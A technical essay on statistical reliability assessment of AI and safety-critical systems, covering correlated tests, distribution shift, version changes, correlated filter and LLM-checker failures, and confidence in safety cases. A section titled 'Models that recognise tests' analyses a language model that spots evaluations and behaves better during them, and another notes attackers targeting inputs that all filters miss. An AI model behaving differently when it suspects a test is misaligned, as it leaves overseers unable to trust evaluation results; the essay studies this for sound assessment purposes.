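An assessor seldom knows λ. Salako and Zhao ask only for φ, the assessor's probability that the tests are positively dependent, and then find the worst prior that agrees with it. As before, θ is the prior probability that the system meets the engineering goal ε, and b is the looser bound that the assessor wants to claim. The worst prior puts φ on a system with λ equal to 1 and a failure probability just above b. The guaranteed confidence after n clean tests is then:

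P(p ≤ b) ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

For the billing assistant, let θ = 0.5, ε = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, as in the first example of conservative Bayesian inference. The table compares an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent with one who gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between them.

| Clean conversations | Certain of independence | 5% doubt |
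|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 68% |
| 2,994 | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| 4,400 | 98% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 79% |
| 30,000 | practically 100% | 33% |
| 50,000 | practically 100% | 6% |

With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at 85% and never reaches 95%. Early on, the clean record is mainly evidence against a bad assistant whose failures are independent. Once that explanation has become implausible, the remaining candidates are an assistant that just meets the goal and a worse one whose results are perfectly correlated. The first should fail about once in 10,000 conversations, so it would be very unlikely to complete 50,000 without a failure. The second would almost certainly produce such a record, so each further success shifts the odds towards it.

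The decline also occurs with smooth priors, not just with priors that have only a few points. Salako and Zhao considered three assessors with Beta priors, whose initial confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 ranged from 60% to 83%. Each assessor gave a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. In all three cases, the guaranteed confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

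Doubt about negative dependence had no visible effect. Negative dependence might arise if a tester mixed hard cases among easy ones, so that failures and successes tended to alternate. But a system with that pattern of results would be unlikely to pass a long series of tests, so a record with no failures is evidence against negative dependence.

Perfect correlation may deserve a 5% probability, strange as it seems, because it can represent a fault in the testing. For example, the test generator may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the oracle may miss the failures that occur. Under either fault, an assistant that passes one test passes them all, and more tests of the same kind cannot reveal the problem. Taken literally, perfect correlation implies that an assistant that passes its first test will never fail in the same run, so the falling confidence in the bound would not mean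 that the next conversation is riskier. The falling confidence matters if real use starts a new run or if the testing has such a fault.

### A system that may have no faults

Confidence does not decline if the assessor has grounds to believe that the system might have no faults at all, as with simple reactor protection software. Here θ is the probability that p is exactly zero. A fault-free system passes any number of tests, so a long clean record never counts against it. But the record cannot separate it from a perfectly correlated system either, and the guaranteed confidence levels off at:

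θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ at 0.7, φ at 0.05 and b at 1 in 10,000, the ceiling is about 93%. Raising it to 99% would require a φ of about 0.007 or less, which only evidence about the tests themselves could justify. In the worst case, where φ is at least 1 − θ, the guarantee stays at almost exactly 70% from the first test onwards, because the assessor has not ruled out any of the ways in which a bad system could pass every test.

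### How a failure can raise confidence

A perfectly correlated system either always succeeds or always fails, so a record that contains both successes and failures rules it out. Perfect correlation can then no longer explain the successes, which was the reason for low confidence. The tests can still be positively dependent, but only with λ below 1, and a system with that dependence becomes less likely to have produced the record as further successes accumulate.

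In the billing example with 5% doubt, suppose the assessor is also sure that p is at least 1 in a million. If one conversation in the middle of the 30,000 fails, the guaranteed confidence is about 94%, compared with 33% if none fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes the same effect for self-driving cars, which need more miles to reach a given confidence when there are more failures, and more still when the failures occur on consecutive miles.

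*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also describes confidence as eventually approaching certainty after a few failures. In the billing example, however, confidence rises only temporarily. With one failure in 100,000 conversations, the guaranteed confidence falls back to about 46%, because an assistant that only just meets the goal should have failed about ten times by then. That record is more likely to come from a worse assistant whose failures occur in long but very infrequent runs.

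The effect also requires prior confidence in the system (θ) to be greater than prior confidence in positive dependence (φ). Otherwise, under the worst prior, the test results of every good system can be perfectly correlated. One isolated failure then rules out all the good systems, and the guarantee is zero however many successes follow.

Failures are still undesirable, and an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent always gains more from a clean record. But a failure proves that the tests can make the system fail and that the oracle can detect it. An assessor could check the oracle separately by giving it conversations already known to be bad, though this would not show whether the test inputs are too easy.

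### When assuming independence does little harm

The i.i.d. assumption is most reasonable when demands are rare and the system and its surroundings return to the same state between them. A reactor protection system can meet this condition, and so can a chatbot that starts every conversation with an empty memory, if the testers sample conversations from real use independently of one another.

Assuming independence is also fairly safe in short test campaigns. In the table above, 5% doubt about independence lowers the confidence after 1,000 failure-free conversations by only three percentage points. Salako and Zhao found that the two calculations stay close for longer when the assessor starts with more confidence in the bound.

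Whether the system could be fault-free matters a great deal in long test campaigns. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who assumes the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1 in 27,000 if the software may be fault-free, or 1 in 21,000 if the assessor can claim no better than a goal of 1 in 100,000 beforehand. In the second case, assigning a probability of less than 0.5% to positive dependence between tests weakens the bound to about 1 in 10. An assessor relying on such a long record would therefore need to be almost certain that the tests are independent.

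With grouped questions, independence is a good approximation when both the groups and the correlation within them are small. Comparing two models on the same questions can remove much of the dependence, because a hard passage lowers both scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the remaining dependence on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. For nine pairs of closely ranked models, the median correlation of the score differences within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was still 1.88 because the groups are large. For two pairs, the design effect was 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between those models came mainly from particular subjects.

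Differences between groups also don't reduce the coverage of intervals if the mix of groups is fixed in advance. Qiu divided the problems of another benchmark, MATH-500, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when each sample contained only 12 of these combinations, chosen at random, and 99% when every sample had the same mix. An assessor who knows what share of the billing assistant's conversations concern refunds can therefore fix that share in the tests, and need not treat refund conversations as a source of extra uncertainty.

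A low estimate of correlation is evidence against only the kinds of dependence that the model can represent. In the Klotz model, each result depends directly only on the one before it, so the model would miss the effect of an agent's mistake that causes trouble forty steps later. It also holds p and λ constant, so it does not account for failures that become more common at busy times of day or for changes made by a software update.

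## From test conditions to real use and new versions

Even with a justified prior and a failure model that fits, a posterior applies only to the conditions the tests sampled. Suppose a language model fails on 1% of coding tasks and 10% of legal tasks. A software company that gives it nine coding tasks for every legal one faces a failure probability per task of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. A law firm with the opposite mix faces 9.1%. The chance of getting through 20 tasks without a failure is 68% for the software company and 15% for the law firm.

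If an assessor draws 10,000 test tasks from the software company's mix, the system will fail about 190 of them, and the 95% credible interval for its failure rate will run from about 1.6% to 2.2%. That interval is right for the software company but far too low for the law firm. More tests from the same mix would narrow the interval without moving it towards the law firm's rate of 9.1%.

### Reweighting the results

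An assessor who recorded each task's type can reuse the results by reweighting them. The 10,000 tests include about 1,000 legal tasks, of which about 100 fail. Giving the legal results 90% of the weight produces an estimated failure rate of 9.1% for the law firm, with an interval from about 7.4% to 10.8%. The interval is wide because most of the weight falls on a tenth of the tests.

The same correction works for tests that deliberately favour difficult cases. Their raw failure rate is a poor guide to real use, but Zhao notes that an assessor can weight each result by how common the case is in real use compared with the tests. Weighting cannot correct for inputs that real users send but the tests never included, because there are no results to weight.

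The assessor also has to know the real mix. *More Agents, More Reliable?* estimates it from a log of past use. If m of the M logged tasks are legal, the expected share of legal tasks lies between two values:

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s is the weight of the prior, measured in tasks. If s is 2 and two of the ten tasks in the log are legal, the share of legal tasks lies between 17% and 33%, so the model's failure probability lies between 2.5% and 4%. If 200 of 1,000 logged tasks are legal, both bounds on the failure probability are about 2.8%.

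That calculation assumes that future users will resemble past ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out that the way people use language models changes over time and varies by place and user group. It compares the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data with those that arrive after release. The validity of a reliability estimate depends instead on how closely the test prompts resemble the later ones.

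### Partial pooling

Dividing the tests by type can leave very few in each group. Suppose the law firm mostly drafts contracts, and only 20 of the test tasks were contracts, all of them successful. Treating contracts separately gives an observed failure rate of 0% from almost no data. Treating them as ordinary legal work gives 10% and ignores the 20 successes. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between:

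estimate = (k + νm) / (n + ν)

Here k is the number of failures in the group's n tests, m is the average failure rate of related groups, and ν is the weight given to that average, measured in tests. With m at 10% and ν at 30, the estimate for contracts is 6%. If the model had completed 2,000 contract tasks without a failure, the estimate would be 0.15%, because the group's own results would far outweigh the average.

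A hierarchical model estimates m and ν from the data. The more similar the groups' failure rates are, the larger the estimate of ν and the more each group's estimate draws on data from the others. HiBayES, which Luettgau and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies such models to AI evaluations. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe it, HiBayES uses priors that carry little information, produces a single posterior, and relies on the assumption that the test data represent real use.

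When a group has no failures, pooling can make the upper limit on its failure probability depend on failures in other groups. *More Agents, More Reliable?* tested three models on extracting official hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. For substances with a single statement, none of the models failed in about 20 runs each, yet the paper gives upper limits of 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7% for their average failure probabilities on these substances. The limits differ because of the substances with several statements, where the models failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. Pooling is reasonable if the two tasks need the same skill, but an assessor can't treat the resulting limits as based on single-statement substances alone. The runs were also repeated attempts at only nine substances, so the limits are probably too low.

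A strong prior can decide the result. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) simulated two models, A and B, that were equally good at two tasks, with B slightly better at a third that had only 200 questions. An interval from resampling the data could not separate the models, but a Bayesian interval correctly favoured B. However, the priors put B's accuracy at 52.5% and A's at 50%, and each carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task. With a 50% prior for both models, the estimated gap would shrink from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.1, and the interval would include zero.

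### HIP-LLM

In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues introduced HIP-LLM, which adds usage weights and sets of priors to a hierarchical model. It divides a language model's tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Partial pooling shares information between subdomains within a domain but not between domains, on the grounds that coding and law depend on largely separate skills. An assessor who disagrees can place both under one larger domain.

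The overall failure probability is a weighted sum:

p = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the failure probability in subdomain j of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks.

The assessor gives ranges for the priors instead of exact values. For example, they might expect a success rate between 80% and 90% in a domain, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 earlier observations. HIP-LLM updates many priors from within these ranges and reports a posterior envelope, the band between the lowest and highest resulting curves.

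The experiments tested four models on two sets of Python problems (MBPP and DS-1000) and two sets of reading questions (BoolQ and RACE-H). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they weighted each test set by its size, which gave the reading questions 85% of the total weight. The last column below applies those weights to the observed accuracies.

| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Weighted accuracy |
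|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 81% |

The paper's posterior results don't fit these accuracies. They give every model about an 80% to 87% chance of succeeding on the next task and rank GPT-4o second, although its weighted accuracy is clearly the lowest. The test sets are too large for the priors to explain the gap, so the published ranking is unreliable. A model with 81% accuracy has only a 12% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

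The experiment on usage weights is more convincing. Increasing the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90% more than triples GPT-4o's failure probability on reading tasks, but raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from about 11% to 15%. An assessor who is unsure how customers will use a model can therefore estimate its reliability more precisely if it performs similarly across tasks.

A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods. With 1,900 tests and the correct usage weights, separate Beta models with uniform priors missed the true rate by 0.8 percentage points and HiBayES by 1.1. HIP-LLM gives a range of estimates, with errors from 0.4 to 1.2 points. When the weights were instead based on the size of the test sets, the errors rose to 1.3 points for both simpler methods and to between 1.1 and 1.5 points for HIP-LLM.

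With 19,000 tests, the simpler methods did slightly better with the wrong weights than with the right ones, so chance must have mattered more than the weights. For two of the three sets of weights, HIP-LLM's reported medians also lie outside its own 90% intervals, which is impossible. The simulation therefore doesn't show that HIP-LLM is more accurate. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how far the answer depends on the prior.

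HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memory by giving one model about 300 reading questions in a single conversation. They represented memory as a rise in the success rate from 91.5% to 94% or 94.5%. This approach still treats the tasks as independent, so it provides little information about errors that carry over from one task to the next.

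HIP-LLM therefore excludes agents and long-context use, where earlier steps affect later ones. For an agent that keeps notes, the relevant input is everything that has happened since its last reset, which a list of task types and their frequencies does not describe. The paper suggests treating a whole interaction as one unit and modelling how its hidden state changes, but its method doesn't yet do this.

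### Evidence from an earlier version

A change to the system raises the same problem as a change of users, because the old results come from a different system or different conditions of use than the ones being assessed. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only if the system and conditions were identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant evidence.

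Their alternative is to ask how confident the assessor is that the new version, or the new place of use, is no worse than the old one. Different evidence supports this claim in different ways:

- Engineers may have fixed known faults. The new version is then probably better, but fixes sometimes introduce new faults, and records of similar fixes can show how often.
- Engineers may have added a safety check. If it works as intended, the new version fails only on inputs where the old one also failed.
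- Testers may have used a harder mix of inputs than real users will send. If the legal and coding failure rates stay the same, a test with 50% legal tasks gives a higher failure probability than real use with 10%.

Each argument can fail. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) recall that the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 and was wrongly believed to be no more demanding than the earlier rocket.

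Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to include an assessor's confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose version A of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed for 95% confidence in human-level safety, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no fatality-free miles of its own. With 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million.

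The formula shows why a little doubt is so expensive. Let θ be the prior confidence that A meets the engineering goal ε, φ the confidence that B is no worse than A, and b the bound that the assessor wants to claim for B. Let p₀ be the lowest fatality rate considered possible, and n_A and n_B the fatality-free miles of each version. The worst prior has three possibilities, whose weights after the tests are proportional to:

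- G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B), where both versions just meet the goal;
- H = (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(n_A + n_B), where both versions are just worse than the bound;
- J = (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)^(n_A) (1 − b)^(n_B), where A is almost perfect and B is just worse than the bound.

The guaranteed confidence in B is G / (G + H + J), or zero if θ + φ is 1 or less. A's record is strong evidence against H. It is very weak evidence against J, because an almost perfect A would produce a clean record anyway, so only miles driven by B can rule out J.

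B needs 170 million miles, while A needed only 69 million with no predecessor to help it, so a reader might reasonably ask why the assessor shouldn't ignore A and start again. Zhao and colleagues reply that the assessment of A started with 90% prior confidence in the goal, whereas B has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than A.

Giving B the same 90% confidence in the goal does not fully solve the problem. With slightly different rates, Salako and colleagues find that one version assessed alone needs 75.5 million miles, while their formula for two versions, with 80% confidence that B is no worse, requires about 87 million from B. This is because the worst prior can make B good in cases where A would fail on practically every mile. A's first mile without a failure rules out those cases, which removes some of the support for B.

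### When a long clean record hurts

A long enough record for A can increase the testing that B needs. The table applies the formula from Zhao and colleagues to longer records, with θ at 90% and the same target for B.

| Fatality-free miles by A | Miles B needs if φ is 99% | Miles B needs if φ is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 167 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

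If A only just met its goal, it should cause about 11 deaths in 100 billion miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance suggests that A is much better than the goal. The assessor stated only that B was probably no worse than A, which leaves open how good B is if A is almost perfect. The worst prior consistent with that statement puts all the doubt about B in the case where A is almost perfect. As A drives more miles without a death, that case becomes more likely, and B therefore becomes more likely to be bad.

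Salako and colleagues tried several versions of the claim that B is no worse than A, including one with the same confidence across three ranges of A's failure probability. That version eventually required the least testing of B, but the requirement still grew without limit. To prevent this, the assessor needs evidence that an excellent A makes a bad B unlikely, for instance because the two versions share the parts responsible for safety.

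### Why the old distribution is not a cautious prior

An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might use A's failure distribution as the prior for B. Littlewood and colleagues show that this choice is optimistic once B starts passing tests, even though it seems cautious because B can only be better than the prior implies.

In the example, A's distribution has an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Before B is tested, this average is also the correct worst case for B. After B passes 100,000 tests, updating A's distribution gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 112,000, but the correct worst case is about 1 in 38,000, nearly three times as high.

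The difference arises because A's distribution includes some very high failure probabilities. Tests without failures quickly rule these out, which makes the remaining distribution look good. But if A were that bad, B could be a moderate improvement that fails rarely enough to pass many tests but too often for safe use. Using A's distribution for B leaves out this possibility.

The result is weaker when the assessor knows less about A. If the assessor is only 99% confident that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands, B's worst-case expected failure rate never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests B passes. To get a stronger result from the claim that B is no worse than A, the assessor also needs some belief that A might be much better than this bound.

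### Falling disengagement rates

A disengagement occurs when the human supervisor of a self-driving car takes over during a test, or when the car hands over control. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, and their rate has tended to fall as the technology has developed. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found them useful for forecasting. They argue that such forecasts help with planning road tests but should not be used to decide whether a car is safe.

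One reason is that the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the car. Nervous supervisors take over when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones fail to take over in dangerous situations that happen to end without harm. As a car improves, its supervisor may come to trust it and pay less attention, so the rate could fall partly because the supervisor misses more of the cases that need intervention. Judging companies by this rate would also give them a reason to discourage interventions.

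Another reason is that the failure rate can trend downward even if some updates make the car worse. The assessor wants to know about the version now on the road, but the trend is based on earlier versions. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecast would underestimate the failure rate until failures began to appear.

Zhao and colleagues would accept a trend as a source for the prior if the data excluded spurious disengagements and included the dangers that were missed. The forecasting method would also need a record showing that its 99% confidence forecasts are right about 99% of the time, and few people have checked these methods at such high confidence levels.

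### Models that recognise tests

A language model may recognise a test from its format or from details that seem contrived, and may then behave differently from how it would with a real user. Reweighting the test results can't correct this mismatch. If the model recognises every test, the assessor has no results showing how it behaves when it treats the task as real.

Suppose the billing assistant recognises a share r of test conversations and never fails in those. In the rest, and in all real conversations, it fails with probability p. If the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean tests is:

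P(n clean tests) = [1 − (1 − r)p]^n

With r at 90%, the 2,994 clean conversations count as only about 299. Under a uniform prior for p, the assessor's confidence that the assistant fails at most once in 1,000 real conversations drops from 95% to about 26%. The assessor can now claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 100. If r is 100%, the tests provide no information about real use, and confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim stays at 0.1%, its value under the prior.

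The assessor seldom knows r, the proportion of tests that the system recognises, and cannot infer it from clean results. An assistant that recognises no tests and fails once in 1,000 conversations has the same chance of passing as one that recognises 90% of tests and otherwise fails once in 100. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two assistants, so the conclusion about reliability in real use depends on the prior for r, and leaving r out of the model amounts to assuming that it is zero.

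Remarks in a model's written reasoning that a conversation may be a test can provide some evidence of recognition. But a count of such remarks is not an estimate of r, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. A model that suspects a test as often in real use as in testing, and reacts the same way each time, would have the same failure probability in both settings.

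A better check is to compare failure rates on the same tasks with and without the details that give a test away. Testers can also replay recorded customer conversations, although a model might detect that a replayed account or file no longer responds normally. Real use avoids this problem, so a company could begin with a small number of real conversations in which staff review each answer before it reaches the customer. That would only help if the model did not treat the review as a sign of a test.

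## Combining probabilities across safeguards, evidence and claims

A safety assessment rarely depends on a single failure probability. A company may place two filters between the billing assistant and its customers, run several evaluations, and base its decision to launch on an argument with dozens of claims. Assessors often multiply the resulting probabilities, as in P(A) · P(B). This gives the probability of both A and B only if the two are independent. Otherwise the second factor must be P(B | A), the probability of B given A.

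### When two filters miss the same inputs

Suppose two filters check every answer from the billing assistant, and each misses 1% of the answers that disclose private details. If the filters' misses are independent, multiplying the rates gives the share of disclosures that both miss, 1 in 10,000. If all the misses instead fall on the same hard tenth of disclosures, such as those that spread the details over several sentences, each filter misses 10% of the hard cases. Even if the filters work independently within that group, both miss 1% of it, which is 1 in 1,000 of all disclosures.

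The general result comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification so that a correct version can make up for a faulty one. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the result to AI systems that write and check software. If b(x) is the chance that one safeguard fails on input x, and t(x) is the chance that the other does, then:

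P(both fail) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E and Cov denote the average and covariance over the operational profile. In the example, the product is 1 in 10,000 and the covariance is 9 in 10,000. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would reduce the joint miss rate to 1 in 10,000, not to the 1 in a million obtained by multiplying the three individual miss rates.

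Eckhardt and Lee's model gives every version the same difficulty function, so the covariance cannot be negative, and versions that are merely developed separately fail together at least as often, on average, as they would if their failures were independent. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. The difficulty function can then differ between teams, so the covariance can be negative. For example, if one filter misses only disclosures spread over several sentences, and the other misses only short ones in foreign languages, no disclosure gets past both.

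Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence. The ratio is 10 in the example, 1 under independence, and below 1 if forced diversity works as Littlewood and Miller hoped. An assessor can also compare one filter's miss rate on the cases the other missed with its usual miss rate, which are 10% and 1% in the example. Both methods require a lot of data. With a uniform prior, showing with 95% confidence that the filters jointly miss at most 1 disclosure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 disclosures without a joint miss. Multiplying two separately measured miss rates requires much less data but leaves out the covariance.

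The covariance also depends on who uses the system. An attacker who discovers the hard tenth and triggers only disclosures of that kind will get 1% of them past both filters, 100 times the rate given by multiplication.

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards at once. Suppose both filters run on the same server, which is down for 1 answer in 2,000 while the assistant keeps working. Even if the filters were otherwise independent, about 6 in 10,000 disclosures would get through, five of them because of the outage.

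In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program written by different people from one specification. Each version was very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents, keeping the original acceptance test and definition of failure. Ghanem reports that two 2026 replications with coding agents found substantial common-mode failure.

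### Shared errors among language models

Many companies use one language model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers accept the same false claim in terms of their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they are not. When errors are rare, even a small correlation makes joint errors much more common. The correlation between the two filters' misses is only 0.09, but joint misses are ten times as common as they would be if the misses were independent.

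Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, mostly by reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly. The models made so many errors that they would often have been wrong together even if their errors were independent, so the result may not carry over to safeguards that rarely fail. If two filters each missed 1% of cases, the same drop in correlation would reduce their joint misses by more than a quarter.

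Measuring the errors two models share normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by giving both models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This method gives only a minimum for shared error, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

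In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The vote included some much weaker models, so its failure to match the best one does not prove that the models shared errors. It is more informative to compare the vote with the result expected if errors were independent. In that case, a majority of 15 models with these accuracies would be right on about 98% of the questions. Some of the shared errors occurred because a few of the hardest questions referred to documents that the models had not been given.

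Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence, because each question had four options, and at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured each error in powers of ten. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 such answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model are equivalent to only 1.10, and averaging them typically reduced the error by 1.7%.

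These results closely match Eckhardt and Lee's model. On any one question, a model's answers varied independently around its average error. The correlation arose because some questions pushed nearly every answer in the same wrong direction. Debate reduced the spread of the models' answers by 93% but left this shared error unchanged, so agreement after a debate was not evidence of accuracy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Larger models may share less error on such questions, though Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading models whose judgements provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

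Choosing models for their differences can help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their responses to the same prompts compressed together, a sign of shared structure in the text. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not help once this measure was held fixed.

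A safeguard that does not rely on a language model may add more protection than one that does. Ghanem argues that deterministic tools and formal proofs do not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. The billing company could use a database lookup to block any answer containing another customer's account number. The lookup would catch the number however the assistant phrased the sentence around it, but would miss other kinds of private details.

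### Evidence counted twice

Several evaluations of one system can overlap in the same way. Each result multiplies the odds on a claim by the result's likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. If 90% of safe assistants and 18% of unsafe ones pass an evaluation, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 for the claim that an assistant is safe.

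If the billing assistant passes three such evaluations, and the assessor started with even odds that it was safe, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 125 to 1, or 99.2% confidence. This is correct if the evaluations are independent among safe assistants and also among unsafe ones. If the second and third evaluations repeat the first, with the same questions and the same grader, they add no evidence and the odds remain 5 to 1, or 83%.

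Most sets of evaluations fall between these extremes, and the assessor needs the likelihood ratio of each result given the earlier ones. Suppose safe assistants still pass each evaluation 90% of the time. Among unsafe assistants, 60% of those that passed the first evaluation also pass the second, and 80% of those that passed both also pass the third. The likelihood ratios for passing the second and third evaluations are then 0.9/0.6 and 0.9/0.8, and the final odds are only about 8.4 to 1.

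Further passes can be worse than exact repetition because they can lower confidence, as they did with correlated tests of one system. If the 18% of unsafe assistants that pass do so every time because they recognise tests, the odds after three passes are only about 4 to 1.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. A developer might look for new types of attack by monitoring dark web discussions and sharing reports with other companies' security teams. How much the second source adds depends on how often it reveals attacks that the first misses, and it adds nothing if both always find the same attacks.

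Assessors can also count their prior twice. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Assuming the two methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts, 5% and 10%, to get a remaining doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence.

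Multiplying the doubts left by two methods works if each method's figure is the chance that the method on its own establishes the claim. It fails if the figures are posterior probabilities that already include the assessor's prior. Suppose experience with similar programs had made the assessor 90% confident before either check, and the code analysis left that figure unchanged. The analysis then provided no information, so the correct confidence is the 95% from testing, but multiplying the 10% and 5% doubts still gives 99.5%.

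Bloomfield and Rushby allow for uncertainty about independence by multiplying the combined confidence by the probability that the methods are independent. If the assessor is 90% sure that they are, the overall confidence falls to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the formula counts confidence as zero if the methods overlap. Testing would still support 95% confidence even if they overlapped completely, and including that case raises the overall confidence to about 99%.

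### Confidence in a chain of claims

A safety case usually divides one broad claim into narrower ones that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues followed the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which records specific doubts about an argument and how the developer has dealt with them. They examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It argues that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three claims support this conclusion:

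- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the safety case no longer holds.

The calculation uses seven probabilities. Each of the three claims has two, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for a supporting assumption, such as that a drill resembles a real emergency. The seventh is for the assumption that the three claims together establish the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues multiplied illustrative values for all seven and got about 20% confidence in the conclusion. For 95% confidence, each of the seven would have to be about 99.3%. A complete safety case has many more parts, and with 70 equally uncertain parts, each would have to be about 99.93%.

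Their other method, the sum of doubts, subtracts all the doubts from 1:

P(all claims true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here each d is the probability that one part is false. With the illustrative figures, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. When confidence in every part is 99.3%, the two methods give almost the same result.

Only the product method needs to assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming it. Subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 gives the lower limit that coherence places on the probability of "A and B". The same method extends to more claims and holds under any dependence between them. The result is exact only if no two doubts can be true at once. With two independent doubts of 10% each, for example, the chance that at least one is true is 19%, less than the sum of 20%.

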